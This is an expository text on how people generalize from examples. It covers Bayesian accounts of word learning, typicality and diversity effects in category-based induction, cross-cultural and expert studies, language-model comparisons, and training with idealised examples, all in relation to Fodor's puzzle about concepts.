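Most of the experiments concern a choice between levels of a hierarchy. Rosch called mid-sized categories such as dogs, trucks and peppers "basic-level". Their members have a lot in common and differ clearly from other things. Dalmatians belong to a narrower, "subordinate" level and animals to a broader, "superordinate" one. The basic-level bias is a preference for taking a new noun to name a basic-level category.

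Xu and Tenenbaum tested 22 students with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students helped a puppet called Mr Frog, who spoke another language, find the objects he wanted. On each trial they saw one or three examples of a new word and chose other examples from 24 pictures. If the example was a Dalmatian, for instance, the pictures showed two more Dalmatians, a Labrador, a basset hound, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles.

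They then ran the experiment with 36 three- and four-year-olds, using toys. The children often picked very few, perhaps because choosing freely among 24 toys was too demanding. Some were especially keen on the Dalmatians, which came from a line of toys based on a popular film. In a third experiment, with another 36 children, Xu and Tenenbaum replaced the Dalmatians with terriers and asked about ten toys one at a time ("Is this a fep?"). The table shows how often participants extended the word to other types within the same basic-level category, such as the Labrador and the basset hound.

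| Examples | Adults | Children choosing freely | Children answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 31% | 40% |
| Three of one type (e.g. Dalmatians) | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| Three from one basic-level category (e.g. different dogs) | 91% | 47% | 75% |
| Three from one superordinate category (e.g. different animals) | 91% | 53% | 88% |

Both adults and children chose a narrower meaning after three similar examples than after one. In the third experiment, children who saw only one example heard its name three times, so they heard the word as often as children who saw three. The children's answers seem to depend on how many different objects had the name, not just how often they heard it. This narrowing is a problem for simple theories of association, because dog features and Dalmatian features accompany the word "fep" equally reliably.

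To compare these answers with Bayes' rule, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a set of possible meanings for the words. They had the adults rate how similar pairs of objects were, and used the ratings to group the objects into a tree of nested clusters, each of which was a possible meaning. Looser clusters counted as larger, and clusters that stood out from their surroundings had higher priors. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' answers, and 0.99 once Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten. For the children in the third experiment, the extra weight lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.89.

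In the tree, the cluster of all the dogs contained a slightly smaller cluster, roughly the dogs with large areas of white. The size principle alone would usually favor the smaller cluster when the examples fit both. But the smaller cluster barely stood out from the other dogs, so its prior was 0.023, compared with 0.131 for all the dogs. STEREOTYPIC DOG might also have a lower prior than DOG, because typical dogs shade gradually into untypical ones. A learner could then have a reason to prefer DOG without any special preference for general concepts, although a long enough random sample of typical dogs would still outweigh the difference in priors.

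### Who chose the examples

People who teach words rarely choose examples at random, so what a learner should conclude depends on what the teacher was trying to do. A teacher who wanted to show the full range of a word meaning "dog" would include several breeds, so three Dalmatians would be even stronger evidence for "Dalmatian" than under random sampling. A teacher who wanted only clear cases would show typical dogs whether the word covered all dogs or only typical ones. Typical examples would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, and no number of them would change the learner's original preference between the two.

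The same is true if someone picks objects without regard to the word and only then finds out whether it applies to them. Psychologists call this "weak sampling". In "strong sampling", the examples come from the word's own category, and only this kind of sampling leads to the size principle.

In another study from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice the difference. As the chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes, "wug" could mean either circles with lines in them or only the blue ones. In one condition, a knowledgeable teacher picked all the examples. In the other, the teacher picked one and a child who probably didn't know the word picked the rest. People were much more likely to choose the narrow meaning when the teacher had picked all the examples. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) report that in their earlier experiments, too, people narrowed the meaning only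 when an informative teacher chose the examples.

This resembles the test with the ten doorknobs from a shopkeeper's display or a warehouse. At least in this task, people seem to reason about why they are seeing these objects and not others.

### Side by side or one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, proposed a simpler explanation of the narrowing. Xu and Tenenbaum's participants saw all three examples at once, which makes details easy to compare. Someone looking at three green peppers might notice that they all have a dark patch near the stem, and then reject peppers without one.

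Spencer and colleagues tested 58 adults in three experiments. When the examples were side by side, people extended the word to 48% of the other basic-level objects after one example and 11% after three, much as Xu and Tenenbaum would predict. Another group saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each, in a repeating sequence. The effect reversed, and this group extended the word to 31% of those objects after one example and 53% after three. In the last experiment, people extended it to 52% after six examples in sequence, not significantly different from 40% after one. By the size principle, six similar examples should have made people choose a much narrower meaning. Spencer and colleagues also pointed out that children seldom see several Dalmatians together outside the laboratory.

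But in the two experiments with sequences, people also saw the groups of examples before the single ones, whereas Xu and Tenenbaum had shown their adults the single ones first. Spencer and colleagues ran two further experiments with groups first and pictures side by side, and concluded that the order didn't matter, but their figures suggest that it did. The drop from one example to three was only 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in the other, compared with 38 in the original replication.

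Lewis and Frank varied both factors in 12 experiments with 50 adults each. They measured the narrowing by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. When single examples came first, the effect was large (*d* between 1.1 and 1.4), whether people saw the three examples together or one at a time. When groups came first, the effect was close to zero for examples shown together and slightly reversed for examples shown one at a time. Lewis and Frank therefore reproduced the results of both earlier teams, but when they analyzed all the studies together, only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect.

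They suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers treats a single green pepper as the fourth, and so chooses a narrow meaning for its name too. This fits the main result, since the groups differed mostly in how they responded to single examples. But if this explanation is right, responses should depend on whether the single pepper has the same name as the earlier three, and they didn't. Lewis and Frank think people may have paid little attention to the names. They tentatively suggest that the slight reversal occurred because seeing examples in sequence left people less certain.

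The simplest way to avoid such problems is to give each person only one trial. In the unpublished report *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) did this with 411 adults. People inferred a narrower meaning from three examples than from one, and whether they saw the three together or in sequence made no significant difference. Another 100 adults saw the same picture three times and answered no differently from people who saw three distinct examples. People also generalized more widely from dogs than from birds, fish or flowers, so results for Dalmatians may not apply to every category.

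### A rival model

In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the trials each person did first. People chose narrower meanings after three examples than after one, and broader meanings when the three came in sequence than when they were side by side. Caplan found no sign that this narrowing with more examples depended on timing. Spencer and colleagues seem to have been right that timing matters, but wrong that narrowing disappears without a side-by-side comparison.

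Caplan's alternative to Bayes' rule is the Naïve Generalization Model, in which learners build a meaning from features of the examples and don't compare a list of possible meanings. It works roughly as follows:

1. The learner sees a Dalmatian called "wug" and stores each of its features with a weight that depends on how noticeable the feature is.
2. If several examples are visible together, the weights of the features they share add up, to a maximum of 1.
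3. To judge a new object, the learner adds up the weights of the stored features that the object lacks.
4. If the total is below a fixed limit, the object counts as a wug.

In Caplan's illustration, a Dalmatian has a feature of weight 0.3 that poodles lack. An animal counts as a wug if the weights of its missing features total less than the limit of 1, so a poodle counts. A bee also lacks a second feature, of weight 0.8, so its total is 1.1 and it doesn't count. If the learner saw three Dalmatians together, the poodle's total would rise to about 0.9, and one more missing feature of the same kind would exclude it. When examples come in sequence, the learner forms a meaning from the first one. Later Dalmatians fit that meaning, so they make the learner more confident in it but don't narrow it.

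Caplan simulated 1,000 participants with each of 1,024 settings of the model. Every setting led to narrower meanings when three examples appeared side by side and broader ones when they appeared in sequence. When Caplan tuned the model on three of the seven conditions in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, its predictions for all seven were off by about 5 percentage points on average. This shows that a learner could produce the suspicious-coincidence effect without calculating probabilities.

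But the model doesn't fit the later experiments well. A learner who keeps the meaning formed from the first example should treat three Dalmatians in sequence much like one. Lewis and Frank found strong narrowing instead, as did Goldberg and colleagues, and Caplan's own reanalysis also suggests it. The model also leaves out the learner's beliefs about who chose the examples, which Spencer and colleagues admit their account doesn't explain either. Nor does it explain the basic-level bias, which Caplan builds in by making basic-level features more noticeable than others.

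### The blowfish effect

All these studies mainly tested the effect of the number of examples. *The blowfish effect* (Emberson, Loncar and colleagues, 2019) also varied how typical the examples were. According to Princeton University's account of the study, reproduced by Neuroscience News as *The 'blowfish effect'*, children learned four new words on an iPad, two for typical objects and two for unusual ones, drawn from fish, birds, dogs and flowers. They saw one or three examples of each word and then 12 pictures: two of the same type as the examples, two others from the same category and eight unrelated. College students did the same task.

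Both the students and the four- to five-year-olds gave a word a narrower meaning when its example was untypical. When children saw one salmon called a "zak", they usually took the word to mean "fish", but when they saw three, they took it to mean "salmon". When they saw one blowfish, they were more likely to choose "blowfish" than "fish". Emberson and colleagues found that an untypical example narrowed the meaning about as much as three matching examples did, and that the two effects were independent.

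The size principle with even sampling doesn't predict this. If salmon and blowfish are each a tenth of all fish, one salmon and one blowfish are equally good evidence for a narrow meaning. It is different if people expect examples of a word to be mostly typical. Using the same assumptions as for the dogs, suppose there are ten kinds of fish, the five typical kinds make up 90% of the examples, and the learner begins with a 20 to 1 preference for "fish". Each typical kind then makes up 18% of examples of "fish", and each odd kind 2%:

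- After one salmon, the odds are 20 × 0.18, or 3.6 to 1, for "fish".
- After three salmon, they are about 9 to 1 for "salmon".
- After one blowfish, they are 2.5 to 1 for "blowfish".

This reproduces the pattern in the experiment. A blowfish would be a strange choice for someone who wanted to show what "fish" means, so it suggests the speaker meant something else. The same expectation helps keep the general hypothesis plausible after a sample of mostly typical dogs. If people do have this expectation, it could explain both why they generalize beyond typical examples and why they are reluctant to generalize beyond odd ones.

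The study doesn't establish that this is the reason. People might think that strange-looking animals are more likely to have names of their own. This would be a difference in priors, like the higher prior that Xu and Tenenbaum gave to clusters that stand out. The two explanations imply different effects of adding examples, because a prior counts only once while a surprising choice becomes more surprising each time it is repeated. The two effects were found to be independent, which fits the explanation based on priors slightly better. But the difference would be hard to detect if three examples were enough to make nearly everyone choose a narrow meaning.

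Results also vary among typical examples. In data that Caplan cites, the difference between seeing one example and three was about 50 percentage points for Dalmatians, but only 10 or even zero for some other animals, such as goldfish and monarch butterflies. Perhaps people expect many example fish to be goldfish, so three in a row would hardly be a coincidence.

### How far this supports Fodor

Adults often go from one typical example to a whole basic-level category, as Fodor would expect. The blowfish effect strengthens his case in one respect, by suggesting that typical examples are especially good at leading people to a general concept. Fodor had to explain why people get the general concept from a typical doorknob when it is an even better example of the stereotype.

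But the law doesn't determine which general concept people will reach. A salmon can be typical both of salmon and of fish, and SALMON and FISH both cover whole kinds. People tend to choose FISH after one salmon and SALMON after three, although the third is no more typical than the first. Fodor could say that three salmon give people a stereotype of salmon, and that their minds then move from it to SALMON. In that case, the choice between SALMON and FISH is mostly made while people are forming the stereotype, by something that looks very like statistical inference.

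The wug results are harder for Fodor to accommodate. People who saw the same blue circles inferred different meanings depending on who had chosen the circles. A fixed function from stereotypes to concepts should give the same concept whenever the features are the same, unless the stereotype somehow includes information about who chose the examples. The results suggest that people weigh alternatives, something Fodor accepted for grammar but denied for concepts like DOORKNOB.

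He could fairly answer that most of these experiments don't test how people acquire concepts. As Lewis and Frank say, participants had to work out which known concept went with a new label. Adults who take "fep" to mean "Dalmatian" already had the concept DALMATIAN. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that they used mostly familiar categories, although they report similar results with new objects.

Choosing a narrower kind also differs from choosing a stereotype. DALMATIAN covers a whole kind, including a Dalmatian with no spots, so people who narrow "fep" to Dalmatians haven't acquired anything like STEREOTYPIC DOG. In the condition closest to Fodor's puzzle, adults saw three different members of a basic-level category, such as a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt. On average across dogs, peppers and trucks, they extended the word to 91% of the other types available. The available dogs included a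 basset hound, with its long ears and very short legs, but no hairless or three-legged dog.

In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, children extended a word from a single example about half as often as adults did. This is some indication that the basic-level bias is learned, since we might expect a built-in bias to be strongest in young children. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire the bias as they learn how words work. Rosch had found that adults nearly always use basic-level names when they say what an object is, so children have plenty of opportunity to notice this. The comparison with adults isn't conclusive, because the children's hypotheses may have differed from the adults', and because a built-in bias could also take years to develop. But a child who does learn the bias this way could apply it to the next new word, and to an observer it would look just like one of Fodor's facts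 about our kinds of minds.

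## Robins, ostriches and inference to a whole category

People who know what "bird" means still have to generalize when they learn something new about one kind of bird. Suppose a zoologist says that robins have an ileal vein. How likely is it that all birds have one? Psychologists call this kind of inference category-based induction. The fact about robins is the premise, and the claim about all birds is the conclusion. Researchers usually choose properties that people have never heard of, so that nobody can answer from memory. The general hypothesis is that every bird has the vein, and the narrow hypothesis is that only birds much like robins do.

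In the word-learning experiments, people saw one typical fish with a new name and had to work out which category the name covered. In the robin and ostrich task, people already know the category and agree that ostriches belong to it, so they only have to judge how far the property extends.

### Typical and untypical premises

Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, tested 404 undergraduates in three experiments. The students might hear that all the rabbits on an island had a new contagious disease, and then estimate what proportion of the mice had it. Their estimates were higher when the two species were similar. They were also higher when the species known to be ill was typical of its category, but it made no detectable difference whether the other species was typical.

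Disease is an awkward choice of property because people know something about how diseases spread. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, used "blank" properties that people know little about, such as having serotonin as a neurotransmitter, and asked about whole categories as well as single species. Premises about typical members again made conclusions more convincing. By the time of Heit's (2000) review, this was a standard result for inferences from a single case.

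The effect of typicality is hard to isolate because a typical animal also resembles many other animals. Morgan and Johansen (2021), in *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories*, think it is unclear how well studies of real animals have separated typicality from similarity. When Osherson and colleagues asked people to choose between arguing from mice to bats and from bats to mice, people split evenly, although mice are much more typical mammals. They preferred to start from the typical animal only when the question appeared among other pairs and they were told that one argument was always at least slightly better.

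### How well the examples cover the category

Osherson and colleagues explained these judgements with the similarity-coverage model, in which the strength of an argument is a weighted average of two quantities:

strength = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × coverage

Similarity here means the similarity between the conclusion and whichever premise is closest to it. Coverage measures how well the premises represent the smallest category that includes both them and the conclusion. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. For a category with *N* members *k*, and premises *p*ᵢ,

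coverage = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxᵢ sim(*p*ᵢ, *k*)

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the premise it most resembles. If the conclusion is about the whole category, the premises' similarity to the conclusion category is the same as their coverage, so only coverage matters.

The table uses invented similarities for a category of six birds. Each column shows how similar every bird is to the closest premise.

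| Member of the category | Robin | Ostrich | Robin and sparrow | Robin and ostrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hawk | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duck | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ostrich | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Coverage** | **0.55** | **0.42** | **0.57** | **0.73** |

A robin covers the bird category better than an ostrich does because it is fairly similar to more birds. Adding a sparrow as a second premise hardly helps, since the robin already covers the birds that sparrows resemble. Adding an ostrich helps a lot, even though an ostrich is a poor premise by itself. Psychologists call this the diversity effect. For example, most adults think a property shared by lions and cows is more likely to belong to all mammals than one shared by lions and tigers.

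The sizes of the typicality and diversity effects depend on which birds come to mind. Suppose someone thinks of 14 more small songbirds, each with a similarity of 0.9 to robins and sparrows and 0.2 to ostriches. The robin's coverage rises to about 0.8 and the ostrich's falls to about 0.27. Replacing the sparrow with an ostrich as the second premise now adds only 0.05 to coverage, down from 0.17. So a person who mostly pictures ordinary birds should strongly prefer typical premises and care little about diversity.

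The model also predicts the inclusion fallacy, in which people tend to find the argument from robins to all birds more convincing than the argument from robins to ostriches. This is a mistake because ostriches are birds, so the claim about all birds can't be more probable than the claim about ostriches. With *α* at one half, the model gives the argument about all birds a strength of 0.55 and the argument about ostriches a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.38. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found a similar effect when people reasoned from a whole category to its members. People who accepted that all plants have a certain property were more confident that flowers have it than that mosses do, although they knew that mosses are plants.

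These errors matter for Fodor's puzzle. People who judge that all birds have an ileal vein have the concept BIRD and would say that it applies to ostriches. But their judgement seems to be mostly about ordinary birds. They start from a typical example and reach a conclusion worded to cover all birds, though they are prepared to infer less from it than the wording supports.

### What people believe about properties

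Rips explained the typicality effect without the idea of coverage. When people know little about how a property is distributed, they assume that it is distributed like properties they know better. This makes it easy to state the effect in Bayesian terms, because familiar properties provide the prior for unfamiliar ones. Suppose that someone knows 21 properties of birds:

| Which birds have the property | Number of properties |
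|---|---|
| All birds | 4 |
| All ordinary birds, but not ostriches | 8 |
| Robins only | 1 |
| Ostriches only | 8 |

Robins have 13 of these properties and share 12 of them with other ordinary birds, such as ducks. If a new property of robins follows the same pattern, there is a 92% chance that ducks have it too. Ostriches have 12 of the properties but share only 4 with ducks, so for a new property of ostriches the chance is 33%. A robin is therefore much better evidence about most birds than an ostrich is, and since the students were estimating proportions, they were right to give more weight to typical species.

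The robin's advantage disappears for the strict conclusion that *every* bird has the property. The chance that this conclusion is true is 4 in 13 (31%) if robins have the property and 4 in 12 (33%) if ostriches do. Learning that ostriches have it rules out the hypothesis that only ordinary birds do, as the Pekinese did for "dog". The robin would be better evidence for the strict conclusion only if odd species had even more peculiarities than assumed here. People who think a robin is much better evidence may therefore be interpreting "all birds" loosely, which would also explain the inclusion fallacy.

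The diversity effect follows from the same table. If robins and ostriches both have a property, it must be one of the 4 that all birds share. If robins and sparrows have it, it could also be one of the 8 that ostriches lack, so the chance that all birds have it is only one in three.

A Bayesian learner would also consider how the examples were chosen, which is not part of the similarity-coverage model. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) give an example in which six groups of mammals are initially equally likely to be the one that has a certain property. If dogs and wolves have it, three groups remain possible: the dog family with 36 species, placental mammals with 4,000, and all mammals with 5,000. If someone picked the two animals without regard to the property, each of these groups has a probability of one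 third. If someone drew them from a list of animals with the property, the size principle favours the dog family over all mammals by (5,000 × 4,999) / (36 × 35), or nearly 20,000 to 1. Dogs and koalas fit only the hypothesis about all mammals, however they were chosen. Diverse examples should therefore be more convincing evidence than similar ones that all mammals have the property in both cases, but the difference should be larger when the examples come from the list.

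Hayes and colleagues tested this on 184 adults. One group read that the examples were chosen to illustrate the variety of living things with the property. The other read that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. Everyone then rated the same arguments from 1 to 7. Some drew a conclusion from diverse examples, such as one about all mammals from dogs, rats and whales, and others from similar examples, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. Arguments from diverse examples averaged 5.08, and those from similar examples averaged 4.48. As predicted, the difference was smaller in the random-page group. That group also generalized more overall, with an average rating of 5.23 against 4.33 in the other group.

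Besides bringing in the size principle, the instructions probably led people to infer that the property wasn't widespread, because someone trying to illustrate variety could offer only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. Under either explanation, it mattered who had chosen the examples, as it did with the wugs. The diverse and similar examples were equally typical on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the typicality effect also depends on sampling assumptions.

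### Maya farmers and American students

If people prefer typical or diverse examples because of how human minds are built, the preference should appear in people with very different experience of nature. Alejandro López and colleagues looked for it among the Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of northern Guatemala, and among students at the University of Michigan. Their study came out in 1997. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, describe how it worked:

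1. Participants sorted cards with the names of local mammals into groups that "go together by nature".
2. They combined these groups into larger ones and divided them into smaller ones, which produced a family tree of the mammals.
3. The researchers used distances in each community's own tree to find similar and dissimilar pairs of animals.
4. Participants heard that one disease affected a similar pair and another affected a dissimilar pair, and said which disease all the other mammals on an island were more likely to have.

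Students chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 96% of the time, while the Itza' did so only 35% of the time, reliably below chance. But both groups showed the typicality effect.

The Itza' had no general difficulty with hypothetical questions or with the idea of a varied sample. When they imagined buying several bags of corn after inspecting two cobs, they preferred to see cobs from different bags. They seem to have answered the disease questions differently because they knew more about the animals. Disease wasn't a blank property for one woman, who thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice live close together, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably catch the same disease only if something like a bat had bitten them.

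The typicality result is consistent with a built-in preference, but it doesn't require one. In both Guatemala and Michigan, a typical mammal shares more properties with other mammals than an atypical one does. Anyone who learns much about animals could notice this, so even a universal preference could be learned.

In a related study, Coley and colleagues studied where people stop generalizing. Itza' participants and students at Northwestern University considered arguments from a narrower category to a wider one. Both groups were fairly confident in conclusions about categories like trout or oaks, but much less confident in conclusions about all fish or all trees. The students' answers are surprising because Rosch had found that the basic level for American students was "fish" and "tree". The students also knew little about nature. In one survey, fewer than half had heard of the alder or the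 linden, both common near their campus.

Coley and colleagues suggest that the students relied on language. Names such as "red oak" indicate that oaks are a kind with narrower kinds inside it, and people expect the members of a named kind to have a lot in common. This source of generalization would be learned, though it builds on an expectation that children have by about age two. It also shows that a person may extend a new *word* from one salmon to all fish but be much more cautious about extending a new *property* that far.

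### What experts do differently

The Itza' differ from Michigan students in language, schooling and much else, so the comparison can't show that knowledge was responsible. Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Expertise and category-based induction*, therefore tested American tree experts, who included landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers. The experts heard about new tree diseases in three experiments. They judged which disease would affect "more other kinds of trees" in the first and which would affect all trees in the second. In the third, they listed other trees that might catch a given disease. Typicality and diversity had little or no effect on their answers. The experts thought about how a disease might spread and whether it would reach other trees in the same family.

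Results for the experts as a whole may hide differences between occupations. In early figures from Coley and colleagues, taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and maintenance workers 27%. When asked to compare a disease of white pine and weeping willow with a disease of two kinds of birch, nearly all the maintenance workers chose the birches, often because birches are widely planted and catch diseases easily. A college degree made no reliable difference. The maintenance workers may have learned about trees mainly by looking after them, much as the Itza' learn about animals in the forest, whereas taxonomists have more practice with large formal categories.

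Experts who gave these answers may still be able to reason as the students did. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues, 2005) describes a study in which commercial fishermen heard that two sea creatures shared either an unspecified property or a disease. The fishermen extended the property to similar creatures, as students did. They extended the disease especially to predators of the affected creatures, but not to their prey, presumably because an animal can catch a disease from what it eats. Students treated the disease like any other property.

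Coley and colleagues also asked musicians and non-musicians to rate arguments about composers. Under the similarity-coverage model, a technique used by Bach and Bob Marley is more likely to be common to all composers than one used by Bach and Beethoven. When people had to wait 15 seconds before answering, non-musicians gave arguments that were strong under the model an average of 4.45 out of 7 and weak ones 2.80. The musicians' averages were 4.18 and 3.53, which didn't differ significantly. But when other musicians had to answer quickly, their averages were 4.24 and 3.02, much like those of non-musicians. The result is tentative, because there were only 11 musicians in each condition, but it suggests that judging by general similarity is a quick default, which experts set aside when they have time to think of something more specific.

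A default of this kind could be built in, or it could equally be a habit that people learn early and use whenever they know nothing better. The evidence from experts counts more clearly against a fixed rule of generalizing from typical examples regardless of what one knows, because people with enough relevant knowledge often don't follow such a rule.

### Language models

A language model trained only on text has never seen a robin or an ostrich, so any preference it has for typical examples must come from its text, its design or its later training. Early models showed only a weak preference. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), Misra, Ettinger and Rayz measured the probabilities that models gave to sentences that extended a new fact about one member of a category to the whole category. These probabilities only modestly matched people's judgments of which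 members were typical.

In 2022, Han, Ransom, Perfors and Kemp found that OpenAI's GPT-3 reproduced some human patterns, especially those that depend on similarity, but not patterns that require more understanding of the subject. They doubted that making the model larger would help. Their 2024 paper, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared two newer OpenAI models with people on a wider range of these tasks. GPT-3.5 still differed from people in many ways, but GPT-4 matched the general pattern of human answers on almost everything.

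GPT-4 failed to reproduce one human effect, in which an extra premise makes an argument weaker. People who hear that crows and peacocks have a property are fairly willing to believe that all birds have it, but they are less willing if they hear that rabbits have it too. According to the similarity-coverage model, adding rabbits widens the smallest category that fits from birds to animals, which crows, peacocks and rabbits cover poorly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure here is weak evidence about the models that have replaced it.

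*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) studied how models extend a property from a category to its members, such as from birds to sparrows. Models were most likely to do so when the animal both belonged to the category and was similar to it. People likewise extend a property of plants more confidently to flowers than to mosses. A learner that applied "all birds" strictly would ignore similarity once it knew the animal was a bird.

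A match with human judgements is hard to interpret, because the training text could produce it in at least two ways. Text contains many facts about animals, and a model could work out from these that robins share more properties with other birds than ostriches do. It would then have a reason to prefer robins, much like the person with the 21 known properties. People also write down their own generalizations, and psychologists have published these experiments with the answers. A model that had learned to continue such text could give human answers without any general preference of its own. Many chatbots are also trained further on answers that people rate highly, which adds another human influence.

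As with the grammar simulations, a match shows only that a learner could acquire the pattern this way, not that people do. It also doesn't rule out a built-in preference in people, since the text comes from people who may have one. A more informative experiment would train one model on plain facts about individual species, leaving out every sentence that generalizes from a species to a larger category, and train an otherwise identical model on the complete text. If both preferred robins to ostriches as evidence about birds, the facts about species would be enough to produce the preference. If only the model trained on the complete text did, it would probably have learned the preference from human generalizations.

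## Idealised examples in training people and machines

If a robin is better evidence about birds than an ostrich is, a teacher who shows only robins may be helping the learner. Typical examples can't rule out the narrow hypothesis that the concept covers only things like them, but they could be the quickest way to learn a concept that works for most of the cases the learner will meet.

In 1980, Carolyn Mervis and John Pani tested whether people learn categories better from good examples than from poor ones. They used invented objects so that nobody could know the categories in advance. Like natural categories, these had good and poor members. Some people learned a category's name from a good example and others from a poor one, and both groups then had to find the other members. Those who started with good examples were more accurate. *Nature of Categories* lists easier learning from typical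 examples among the standard effects of typicality.

Similarity alone could explain this result, as it could for robins and ostriches. But comparing good examples with poor ones can't show that good ones are enough, and the diversity effect suggests that a mixture of the two might be better.

### Training on clear cases

Some categories overlap, so even an expert will sometimes be wrong. For example, two X-rays may look alike although only one of the patients has a tumour. In 2013 the psychologists Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love predicted that people would learn such categories better from an idealised sample than from a realistic one. One way to idealise a sample is to find the best dividing line between categories A and B, then label everything on one side A and everything on the other side B, even where the real labels are mixed. People trained on idealised samples did better on a realistic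 test than people trained on realistic samples. MindBlog's *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes* (2013) reproduces the psychologists' abstract and part of their argument.

Giguère and Love think this happens because people decide by recalling a few similar cases. Suppose that 70% of the items that look a certain way are As and 30% are Bs. The best policy is to answer A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls one such item and repeats its label will answer A only 70% of the time, and will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Recalling three items and going with the majority raises this to about 61%. More training doesn't help, because 30% of the person's memories will still be of Bs. But if the trainer labels all these items A, the person will remember only As, always answer A, and be right 70% of the time.

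A standard machine classifier uses all its training examples at once. Given enough examples in which As outnumber Bs, it will answer A every time, so idealised labels don't improve its answers. Giguère and Love also modified optimal classifiers to use a random few of their stored examples, and these classifiers showed the same pattern as people.

In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained participants to classify real mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that an earlier group of people had found relatively unambiguous, and the other trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test with images of varying difficulty, but it had trouble with images very different from those it had trained on.

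For Fodor's puzzle, this exception matters more than the overall result, because those images correspond to the Pekinese. The task was also easier than a child's. Every mammogram was either normal or tumorous, so a participant with a narrow idea of both categories could still assign a strange image to the closer one, and would often be right. A child who sees a Pekinese can also decide that it is neither a dog nor a cat. High scores on a forced choice between two categories therefore don't show that someone has the general concept of either.

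### The best twenty examples

Giguère and Love had idealised their samples in several ways. They made the labels consistent, moved the examples away from the boundary between the categories, and reduced the variation within each category. Patil, Kopeć and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a computer to work out which sets of 20 examples would be best. The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories, which we can call "long" and "short". A line's length made one label more likely than the other, but lines of middling length could have either. In their model of the learner,

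probability of answering "long" = *L*ᵞ / (*L*ᵞ + *S*ᵞ)

Here *L* is the line's total similarity to the training lines labelled "long", and *S* is its total similarity to those labelled "short", each with a constant added for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ represents how much of memory the learner can use. If *L* is one and a half times *S*, a learner with γ = 1 answers "long" 60% of the time. With γ = 4.8, the value that best fitted people in one of Giguère and Love's experiments, the learner answers "long" about 87% of the time. With γ = 48, it almost always does.

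The table shows the model's predicted error rates for four training sets. No learner could do better than 21.6%, because the test labels are partly random.

| Training set | Limited memory (γ = 4.8) | High capacity (γ = 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random lines with realistic labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

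The high-capacity learner also gains from idealised examples, though less. With only 20 examples, a few misleading labels can shift the boundary even for a learner that uses every example. A larger random sample would probably remove most of this disadvantage, but not the noise that comes from recalling only a few cases.

Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people on these sets and tested them on 60 lines without feedback. People who had seen clear cases, whether clumped or spread out, did better than the other two groups, as the limited-memory model predicts. Those who had seen two clumps near the boundary did even worse than those who had seen random lines, although their labels were perfectly consistent. When shown the two lines side by side, 97% of all participants could pick the longer one, so the poor results weren't simply due to an inability to see the difference. The clumped and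 spread-out groups did not differ significantly, so variety among the clear cases mattered little here.

A clear example isn't always a typical one. Every length was equally common in Patil and colleagues' test, so no line was statistically typical. The chosen lines were good examples because people were unlikely to confuse them with the other category. A German shepherd is a very typical dog, but someone teaching a child to tell dogs from wolves might do better to leave it out because it looks like a wolf. These experiments therefore support teaching with examples that contrast well with the alternatives, and such examples will often, but not always, be typical members of their category.

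### Expecting a single cluster

In the earlier calculation, a mostly typical sample of dogs favoured the general hypothesis only if the learner expected typical dogs to be common. *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure* (Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak, 1986) tested whether people have a related expectation, that a category's members cluster around one centre and become rarer further out. 48 students saw computer-generated "paintings" made of coloured rectangles and had to learn to recognise the work of one artist. The paintings varied in three measurements, each with ten levels. For half of the students, the measurements of the artist's paintings clustered around one value. For the rest, very large and very small measurements were common and medium ones hardly ever occurred.

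After 20 paintings, students in the first half had roughly the right idea. The others attributed paintings with medium measurements to the artist more often than paintings with the extreme measurements they had seen. Students who saw 150 paintings with extreme measurements showed no clear pattern. In a further experiment, eight students saw 600 paintings over four sessions and learned that the artist preferred extremes.

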